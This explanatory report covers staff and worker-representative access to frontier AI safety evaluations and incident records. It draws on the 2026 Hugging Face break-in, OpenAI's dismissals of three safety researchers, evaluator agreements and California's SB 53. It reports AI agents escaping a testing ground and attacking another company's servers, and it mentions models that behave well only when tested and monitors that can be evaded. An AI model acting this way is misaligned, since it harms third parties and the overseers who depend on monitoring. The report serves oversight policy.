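# Staff and Worker Representatives' Access to AI Safety Evaluations and Incident Records

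## The records, who might see them and why it matters

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They run safety evaluations, which test what harm a model could do, such as helping someone break into a computer network, and whether its safeguards hold. They also keep incident records, which are internal accounts of events in which a model, a safeguard or a person caused harm or nearly did. The public sees some of this material, usually edited. Each company's own rules determine who inside the company sees the rest.

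Those rules were openly disputed in 2026. In July, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the software company Hugging Face. In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the break-in. The company and the researchers disagree about why. The dispute raises the general question of whether employees or worker representatives should have a right to read safety evaluations and incident records, and whether names should stay in those documents.

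### Five kinds of record

Raw evaluation results are the transcripts of what a model did in each test, with the scores and the settings. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) places them in the most sensitive of four classes of information, alongside model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also concludes that an auditor who cannot see such material can offer no real assurance about the model itself. One reason is that a score depends on how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. In an October 2024 entry in the log of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. A model tested that way can look less capable, and so safer, than it is,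 and nobody could tell from the score alone. Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low, and it disclosed the gap in an internal report.

In an internal risk report, a company uses the results to make an argument about risk. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the company issues a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers the threats considered, the evaluation results, the safeguards and how well they work, the remaining risk, and why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a similar process, in which a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews internal reports, assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether to deploy. A risk report contains the company's judgement but omits most of the individual test runs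 behind it.

A system card is the public document that a developer issues with a new model. Anthropic says its system cards and Risk Reports share much of their content, but the Risk Reports add the overall assessment of risk. Because a system card is issued when a model is released, it may come late for staff who work alongside the model before then. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, internally for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. They want developers to write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

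An incident log is a running list of what went wrong in practice, giving the date, system, event, severity and people who dealt with it. A good log includes near misses and false alarms, which a system card need not include. Gomez and colleagues rate incident records as medium to high in sensitivity because they can reveal how teams bypass or reinterpret controls under pressure. Auditors want the records for the same reason, since without them an audit can confirm that a control exists on paper but not that anyone follows it.

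An investigation report reconstructs one event, with a timeline, causes and proposed changes. It explains far more than a log entry does, but it omits the log's other entries, so a reader cannot tell whether the event was the first of its kind or the tenth. It is also separate from the evidence it is based on. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) recounts that OpenAI let two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the Hugging Face break-in. The public then received the organisations' report on what they called a brief investigation, but did not receive the records.

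### Who could read them, and in what form

The narrowest audience is the team involved, which wrote many of the entries and already knows much of what happened, and a far wider one is all staff. Anthropic promises to share final, unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and minimally redacted ones with everybody who holds a regular clearance. The promise does not cover the incident log. It is part of the ninth version of a voluntary policy that dates from September 2023, and the board can approve further changes at any time. Employees whom the company leaves out can complain through its internal channel for noncompliance, but this does not entitle them to see the reports.

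A staff representative reads the records on behalf of others. The representative may be an employee elected by colleagues, such as a safety representative or works council member, or a union officer, who is usually independent of the employer and can bring in experts but may also represent people at a competitor. Workers at firms that use the model, such as a hospital or warehouse, are further removed from the records, because the developer does not employ them and their own employer may have only the system card.

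Developers already share records with outside assessors, whose access is a useful comparison for that of staff. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* reports that the company gave outside testers early versions of GPT-5 and "select evaluation results". In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, went further and called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators a great idea. At a company with clearance levels, different employees may see different records, so the phrase does not define a single level of access.

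The form of a record matters as much as who reads it. In a hypothetical incident, an engineer turns off a monitor during a test, and an AI agent then sends messages outside the company.

| Form | How the entry might read | What a reader can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Identified: the names stay in | "On 3 March Dana Ruiz, safeguards team, turned off the monitor." | Who did what, and whom to ask |
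| Pseudonymised: codes replace names and somebody keeps the key | "On 3 March Engineer 14 turned off the monitor." | Whether the same person appears in other incidents |
| Anonymised: nobody can reasonably be expected to work out who was involved | "In spring a member of staff turned off a monitor during a test." | What happened and perhaps why |
| Aggregate counts | "Four monitoring failures between January and June." | Whether the problem is growing |

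Each step down the table protects Dana Ruiz better but makes the failure harder to understand. If only six people work on the team, deleting her name may protect her very little, because colleagues remember who was on shift.

### Seeing a record and reporting a danger

Suppose an engineer hears at lunch that a new model failed a cyberattack evaluation and that the company released it anyway. The results are in a folder she cannot open. Whistleblower protection, a rule against punishing a person who reports wrongdoing or danger, may shield her if she speaks up, but it does not give her access to the results. She can report only a rumour, which the company can dismiss. If she gets into the folder without permission, she gives her employer a reason to fire her.

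An access right entitles an employee to see the record. If she knows of a failed test, she can look up what happened next. She may find that the team fixed the problem and passed the test a week later, in which case she has nothing to report and has accused nobody. If she finds that nobody repeated the test, she has evidence. She then needs the whistleblower rule as well, because the right to read the record does not protect her from dismissal for what she says about it.

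Public debate about AI company staff has focused on protecting those who speak out. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an open letter, current and former employees objected that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They also objected to confidentiality agreements that stopped them from raising concerns with anyone but the company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise discusses whistleblowing as disclosure by employees and considers whom the law should protect. Both assume that employees already know something worth disclosing, which becomes less safe to assume as developers grow larger and more compartmentalised.

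### What access could protect

In dangerous trades, the traditional reason for giving workers access to records is their own safety. That reason applies only loosely to an AI developer, where most staff work at computers, but it applies better where a model controls equipment. A warehouse worker beside a machine that an AI agent directs has an obvious interest in the incident log, or at least in the entries about similar machines, and in evaluations of how the agent behaves when something unexpected happens. The records can serve this purpose without naming anyone.

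Fair treatment does require names. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that the company told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Korbak, Wang and Balesni add in their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that an allegation about a board-level memo was circulating which nobody had ever put to them. OpenAI, however, told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that the three had broken its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the conduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An outsider cannot tell from public statements which account is right. The file of the internal inquiry might settle it, and an accused employee would need to see her own part of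 that file with names included, because she cannot answer a charge against a pseudonym such as "Engineer 14".

Other employees want to make an informed choice about whether to report a danger, refuse a task or leave. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said incidents such as the Hugging Face hack had increased his fear that AI models were developing faster than companies could control them. That hack happened at another company and had become public. To make a decision about their own employer, employees would need the current risk report and the incident log, though an anonymised version would probably be enough. An engineer deciding whether to refuse a particular task needs only the evaluation results for the model she has to work on.

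Staff may also want to hold a company to its published commitments. The Irish Times reports that this is one of the aims of a new group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. One document they could check is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Comparing such a document with practice requires dated records that the company made at the time. When Anthropic reviewed its own first year under its safety policy, it found that one round of evaluations had finished three days after the three-month limit. The lapse was trivial, but only someone with the internal dates could have noticed it, and the same would be true of a serious lapse.

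Anthropic already relies on informed employees as a safeguard against misleading publication for one type of record, its Risk Reports. The company notes in its policy that many employees will read the unredacted report and "will be in a position to raise concerns" if the public version leaves out too much.

The widest interest is public safety. In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Turner and Scorah (2026) complain that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. They help AI whistleblowers and argue as advocates, but readers can check the order of events. Staff with access to the incident log could have known sooner, though it is less certain that they would have understood what they read or persuaded anyone to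 act. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) mention an encouraging case in which a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But he was a specialist working directly on the systems, and a union officer reading a summary would have less expertise and less access.

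### Reasons to keep the records closed

Security is the most serious objection. Gomez and colleagues warn that a leaked capability evaluation could help cause a catastrophe. For example, a transcript in which a model gives good advice on a weapon would give the same advice to anyone who read it. Descriptions of safeguards are also dangerous, because an attacker who knows what triggers the monitors can avoid it. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, could use the same information.

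Staff access is particularly difficult because employees are among the people the security measures are meant to monitor. Maheshwari and colleagues intend their insider-threat indicators mainly for confidential submission to regulators, not for a public summary. Anthropic's published security plans include several clearance levels and the separation of sensitive assets, partly to reduce the risk from insiders. Giving every employee the right to open every record would undo that design.

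Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason to withhold records from employees than from outsiders. How a company divides its computing power between projects, or which models it builds from which, can reveal its research strategy to a rival. Charnock and colleagues, writing about disclosure outside the company, think developers can handle most such risks by publishing summaries, delaying publication, or giving the details to regulators and trusted third parties under confidentiality agreements. Employees normally have a duty of confidence already, so showing them a risk report should carry less commercial risk, though a union officer who also represents a competitor's staff is a harder case.

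An incident file may also contain personal information about colleagues, such as somebody's mistake, a manager's opinion of it, or an illness that explains it. Anthropic lists personal privacy among its grounds for redacting Risk Reports, along with legal compliance, intellectual property and public safety. Protecting privacy can conflict with fair treatment when an employee who faces blame wants to know who said what about her.

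The objection that is hardest to measure is that wider access would make the records less candid. People record their own errors more readily when they trust the readers, and they might write guarded, uninformative entries in a log open to the whole company, or to a union in dispute with it. But closed records do not guarantee candour either. Korbak and colleagues say that their dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak, and they partly blame unclear rules about working with outsiders. They are parties to the dispute, and an OpenAI research leader denied in a memo that the company dismisses people for raising concerns. But if Korbak and colleagues are right about the cause, a clear rule on who may see what would do more for honest reporting than secrecy does.

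None of these objections rules out partial access to the records. Gomez and colleagues recommend tiers of access, monitored reading rooms and time limits. They cite a case in which OpenAI let Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, inspect the internal reasoning of two models at a limited rate for a limited period. They write about auditors, not staff representatives, but the methods do not depend on who reads the records.

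### Five questions for every case

A worker's right of access can be weaker than it looks, depending on what it covers and what happens if the employer refuses a request. Five questions help to assess such a right, and a short clause in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks from its models, illustrates them. The clause lets employees request and receive a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes it in full.

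1. Who may see? Any employee who asks. The clause does not mention elected representatives or unions.
2. Which records? The test results and the recommendation on capability levels and safeguards, but not incident records.
3. In what form? A summary, so the employee depends on whoever writes it.
4. Under what duty of confidence? The clause sets none of its own, which presumably leaves the employee under her ordinary duties to the company.
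5. With what remedy if refused? The clause names none. An employee could turn to OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found in the framework no guarantee of anonymity or of protection from retaliation for those who use it.

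## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: who saw the incident records

Anthropic promises its staff in writing a full or lightly redacted Risk Report, whereas the April 2025 clause gives OpenAI employees only a summary on request. Google DeepMind focuses mainly on disclosure to governments. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it aims to inform the authorities if a model poses a serious risk to the public that the company has not brought under control. It makes no comparable promise to its staff.

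None of these policies lets ordinary employees open an incident log. After an incident, only the people managers assign to the case and any outsiders the company invites read the records.

### The Hugging Face records

In July 2026, as Associated Press (2026) reported, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing ground and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get information for a task. Hundreds of agents eventually joined the attack, which lasted several days, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

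According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible for the attack. Hugging Face had disclosed it four days earlier, so OpenAI's employees could have read about it in the news before their employer connected it with its own systems.

At OpenAI, safety researchers worked through the agents' chains of thought, the notes a reasoning model writes while it works on a problem. Mikita Balesni has said he took part. OpenAI's leaders also agreed to give access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, but staff disagreed about how much it should see. The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from viewing the company's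 intellectual property. Tomek Korbak objected internally that METR would get too little access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team that worked with METR.

METR then hired Ryan Greenblatt, who had publicly called for an investigation, to help read the logs. Greenblatt was chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, at the time. An outside contractor read records of OpenAI's agents, but the article does not say how many of OpenAI's own employees could read them. It gives the purpose of the limits on METR's access but does not list the logs they excluded.

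METR's report came out in late August, about five weeks after OpenAI had traced the attack, so the outsiders had at most that long to review the material. That was a short time, given that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by METR's count. On 28 July, according to the list of posts on its website, METR set out the questions that outside investigators should answer after such an incident, the access they might need and how they should share their findings.

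METR's report gave many people who work in AI their first detailed account of the attack. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic days later, told the Journal that the report had shocked him. More than a thousand staff at leading AI companies had already signed an open letter in July calling for a slowdown, according to KJZZ. At that point they had only the first public announcements and whatever their employers had told them. The press accounts mention no internal briefing that gave OpenAI's other employees the details sooner.

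During the same weeks, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each lent one researcher to a separate trial in which they attacked the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. According to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the two could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They were accompanied on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was published on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had removed, so readers could not judge how much was missing. Both organisations said they expected more openness in future evaluations.

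### The dismissals of Balesni, Korbak and Wang

The dispute over the three researchers began with a leak about OpenAI's newest model, Astra, not the Hugging Face records. On 1 September the technology news site The Information claimed that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks the company told staff that it was investigating a leak, and its security team called in Balesni, Korbak and Jasmine Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones.

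In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper, with Wang as a co-author, which argued that developers should preserve the chance to monitor a model's chain of thought. By August 2026, Balesni and colleagues had drafted a proposal that companies should agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. Balesni says he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and that he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it.

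The security team found on the phones that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages in chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. A week after the first meetings, OpenAI summoned the three again, at the same hour, and fired them.

OpenAI says an internal investigation found violations of "clear policies for handling sensitive information", and that it did not fire anyone for raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. OpenAI's public statement referred to a "breach of trust" but, as Associated Press observed, was not more specific.

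The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak says that talking to METR was his job and that disappearing messages are ordinary security practice in Silicon Valley. Balesni says that in his exit call the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked its intellectual property. Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had once needed the access for her work, had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove it, and had opened one sensitive message by mistake, which she reported at once. The spokeswoman then told the Journal that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, which leaves it unclear what the company thinks Wang did wrong.

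The public does not know who spoke to The Information, and Greenblatt denies having passed on confidential information. It is also unclear whether the three researchers gave Greenblatt any secret, and the chats may never settle that because some messages deleted themselves. OpenAI's motive is unproven too. Its account has some support, since the investigation followed a news story about a supposed secret and also involved other employees. The researchers' complaint about the procedure is stronger than their claim about the motive. They say that they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, and a company could fail to give one even if it had no wish to silence them.

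Their letter asked OpenAI to keep working with outside safety organisations and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. An OpenAI research leader replied in an internal memo that the company strongly agreed. The two sides therefore publicly agree on the policy but dispute whether three people broke the rules while carrying it out. Korbak now wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. A staff representative who had read an incident record would need the same kind of rules on whom she may discuss it with and how. Whistleblower law would be an awkward substitute, because Korbak says he was doing his assigned job, not reporting wrongdoing.

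### METR's access at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a team from METR "employee-like access". METR had already reviewed Anthropic's material with more limited access. For a trial review in October 2025, it received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). In March 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6. For that review it read five passages missing from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's own internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to a later METR review that drew on the same evidence (METR, 2026). In each case Anthropic chose or prepared much of what the reviewers saw, whereas a team with its own login can also look for material that nobody thought to send.

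The new team consists of six METR employees. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, another Reuters report, says they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. This is probably more access than an ordinary engineer has at a company with several clearance levels, so "employee-like" understates it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

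The team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architectures (the models' internal designs). Anthropic says that architectures are at high risk of leaking because evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when a question depends on them. Excluding privileged material could matter more for incident records, because a company that runs an incident inquiry through its lawyers may be able to withhold much of the file. The published accounts of the agreement include no rule against this.

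METR may publish its analysis of risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic cannot veto it. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the content. These terms are better than those METR and Redwood had in their summer trial at OpenAI. Reuters reported in the same week that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks.

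Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, which NDTV describes as follows.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, on chemical and biological weapons |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions | None |
| Third | Employee-like | Similar to the second tier | METR |

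Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside large banks because a bank understands its own risks better than any outsider. The company concedes that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that a bank does not choose its examiner and cannot remove them.

A separate METR report, one of two published on 5 November, illustrates how redaction works in practice. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to examine how fast the company's models were improving, using staff interviews and internal data, including results for unreleased models. It concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful,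 and that METR says the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He also said that this review began well before the embedded team's work and is separate from it, so the team's reports may be more open.

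METR's other report that day, a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August Risk Report, is relevant to the company's claim that informed employees are a safeguard against misleading publication. METR read the public and private versions of the Risk Report, along with other internal data. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR, an outside group with permission to publish, told the public about this. Under Anthropic's policy, at least 200 employees should also have had the unredacted report. The press accounts do not mention whether any of them complained, and an employee without METR's extra data might not have noticed the problem.

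### OpenAI's agreements of November

Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length, welcomes the choice of assessors and argues that the agreements fall well short of employee-like access. The projects are short trials, the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

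METR's part comes closest to covering incident records. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. It can read the run's monitoring records and set its own priorities within the run. METR had asked for more, including the chance to analyse internal incidents, and gave Hugging Face as an example. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower than METR proposed. It has also agreed in principle to a broader test of its monitoring, but the terms are not yet settled.

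Apollo will keep six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish anything that rests on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. An employee who tells an assessor about an unrecorded incident therefore cannot count on the public hearing of it, even if the assessor believes her. The condition protects the company against rumour and gives assessors a reason to look for documentary proof. But METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, and such interviews lose much of their value if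 the employer can hold back the contents.

Transluce will study the quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations for six weeks and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Of the four, Goodfire has the clearest duty to inform staff, but that duty is to the people who train and repair the models, not to the workforce at large.

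OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, the voluntary pledge on outside auditors that leading AI companies signed in September. The three dismissed researchers consider them a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni recalls that in his last week he asked colleagues why auditors were still bargaining over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised much more. The text of the agreements describes them as a first phase, and thezvi concedes that they could lead to something better.

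### Evaluators and staff representatives compared

An embedded evaluator may not remove the need for a staff representative. METR's team has wide access and expert knowledge, and it may publish, but it works for the public rather than for staff, and its position inside a company depends on an agreement.

Neither METR nor a staff representative would be fully independent. METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for assessing risks, although it says that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access to their models and tokens to cover its use of them. This support does not seem to have stopped METR from criticizing the companies. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. In the summary of the review's original version, METR said that Anthropic's report did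 not adequately support its conclusion. The larger weakness is that the companies decide who evaluates them, a concern that experts raised with Reuters. Colleagues would choose a staff representative, so the employer could not pick a friendly one. However, Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no shares in the company, while AI developers commonly pay their staff partly in shares. With Anthropic preparing to go public in November, a representative who owned shares would have had a personal reason to keep bad news quiet.

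METR's staff know how evaluations go wrong, for instance when a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested. Few union officers could spot that in a transcript. But METR has few researchers too, and its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it struggles to hire enough despite having the money, Business Standard reports. Outsiders also need insiders to guide them, which is why OpenAI made Korbak METR's technical contact. A representative elected from the safety team would already know which log to ask for and whom to ask about it. One elected by the sales department would need an expert adviser, whom the employer would also have to clear for access.

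METR and a staff representative differ more in mandate than in skill. METR's president, Chris Painter, has said that it is accountable to "the public and the public's well-being". It may discover that a monitor failed because an engineer switched it off, and it will want to know how easily that could happen again. A staff representative would ask whether the company treated the engineer fairly, or whether she was on her third night shift, which METR has no particular reason to ask. The representative could also report back to colleagues, within the limits of a confidentiality undertaking. METR's team at Anthropic cannot discuss its work even with METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. The published terms do not oblige the team to brief Anthropic's employees, who will probably read its conclusions when everybody else does.

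Outside evaluators differ from employees most sharply in that the company cannot dismiss them. Anthropic can decline to renew its agreement with METR, but it cannot fire METR's staff, who would keep their salaries. Korbak, who worked on the same investigation as METR, lost his job at OpenAI, by his account because of how he talked to METR. OpenAI disputes that reason. A worker representative employed by the company would run the same risk unless the law or a contract protected her in that role. A union officer employed by the union would not, but he would lack an insider's knowledge. Dismissals can also hinder evaluators. If Korbak is right that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties, METR's access is less useful, because much of what it needs to know isn't written down.

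### What compartments protect and what they hide

Security is the companies' best argument against letting more people read the records, and METR's experience in 2026 supports it. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models and that, in early May, hackers had begun a sustained campaign against its systems, apparently for money and perhaps to get at frontier models. They used AI agents to search for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into giving up their passwords. In the same period, METR accidentally exposed a way to query a database through its public website. It believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive in either incident. METR (2026) says it accepts only phishing-resistant logins, restricts which programs may run on its computers and lets researchers view transcripts only from models they have permission to see. These incidents happened at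 an organisation with such controls, and a union branch with a shared mailbox would be a much easier target.

The danger depends largely on whether copies leave the building. In the summer trial at OpenAI, the two researchers worked under escort on machines that stayed on the premises, and OpenAI says their findings nonetheless strengthened its safeguards. A staff representative could read an incident file in the same way. She would have to rely on her notes and would find it harder to consult an outside expert, but hackers who broke into the union's computers would not find the file there.

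People can also reveal secrets from memory. Reuters reports that AI companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals, and a union officer with members at two developers would raise the same worry. METR walls off its Anthropic team from everyone else to address this. A union could do the same, but its officer would then have fewer people to ask for advice. An employee who serves as a representative adds less of this risk because she already works at the company.

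The leak that OpenAI investigated in September concerned the design of a model. In the accounts of the dispute, nobody alleges that the Hugging Face logs reached the press. Companies have serious reasons to guard designs, and safety is one of them. Pachocki worried that the story about Astra could start an industry-wide race towards models that nobody can monitor, and McCandlish made a similar point about Anthropic's redactions. That reasoning supports restricting access to architectures and training methods, but it gives much less support to restricting access to the account of what an agent did on a particular day, once someone has removed the design details and anything that would help an attacker.

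The two kinds of information can't always be separated. A source familiar with the talks told Reuters that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. The dismissed researchers had raised this problem inside OpenAI when they warned that new architectures could speed up progress and make models harder to understand or control. If an incident log records that an agent deleted files and that its written reasoning gave no warning, a reader without access to the architecture compartment would see a monitoring failure and might recommend a better monitor. A colleague with access may know that the new design makes the lack of warning normal and that the next incident will look the same, so the real decision is whether to use the design at all.

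A company could deal with part of this by disclosing the effect of a design change but not the technical details. A safety representative who is told that "this model writes down less of its reasoning than the last one" knows what to ask about, while a rival would learn little about how to build the model. OpenAI may consider even that too much, since The Information's story reported roughly the same thing. A company could also open its architecture compartment case by case, as Anthropic does for METR, but the company decides each time, and an employee outside the compartment may not know there is anything to request.

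Clear limits on access can protect employees as well as secrets. If Wang's account is right, she asked OpenAI to close off a mailbox she no longer needed, the company left it open for most of a year, and one mistaken click then became part of the case against her. A written list of the records a representative may open, and a system that blocks the rest, would prevent that kind of accident.

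## Frontier AI laws: what employees may report and what they may see

Laws are harder to withdraw than the company policies and contracts that govern access to safety records at OpenAI and Anthropic. Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI developers, and in August 2026 the European Union began to enforce its own rules. All of these require developers to document more about safety and send some of it to the authorities. All except New York's also protect some of the people who report dangers. None gives employees or staff representatives a right to see evaluations or incident records.

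### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and places extra duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. It addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model contributes by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

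The Act's own whistleblower protection applies only to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That definition includes a researcher who tests models for weapons knowledge but not an accountant. An engineer who keeps the servers running could argue that she addresses the risk, but the statute does not settle whether she qualifies. The protection does not cover contractors. An analysis for the California Legislature lists their removal among the amendments to the bill.

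A developer may not punish a covered employee for disclosing information if she has reasonable cause to believe that it reveals either a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act. She may take it to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. An elected safety representative would qualify only if she were a covered employee herself and the company had given her that authority. The list does not include journalists, unions, outside evaluators such as METR, or even the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that receives companies' incident reports.

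Other employees must rely on an older section of the state's Labor Code. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a METR guide for lab staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), explains that this section protects any California employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a breach of state or federal law. They can report it to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate. Such breaches include misleading public statements about catastrophic risk and failure to follow the developer's own published safety framework. The main gap is the lack of protection for reporting a danger that breaks no rule. This gap was a complaint in the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, and California has closed it only for covered employees.

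Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. To use it, an employee needs only a good-faith belief that her information indicates a danger or a breach. The company must update her every month on its investigation and response. Every quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in the report. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) is critical of the law overall, but credits it with recognising the need for a secure channel and making employers post notices of employees' rights. The "Right to Warn" letter had asked for an anonymous process that also reached regulators and an independent organisation.

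The monthly update is the closest SB 53 comes to letting an employee follow an incident, but only employees who have already reported something receive it. The company writes the update and does not have to attach evidence.

The Act provides strong remedies for retaliation. Once a covered employee shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court can grant temporary relief while the case is pending, and must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues when deciding whether to grant it. But temporary relief does not stop the company from disciplining her for unrelated conduct, and a company could well argue that opening a restricted folder was unrelated. The Act protects the disclosure of information but does not address how the employee obtained it.

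Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Office's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally, which is less than a good internal log entry would contain.

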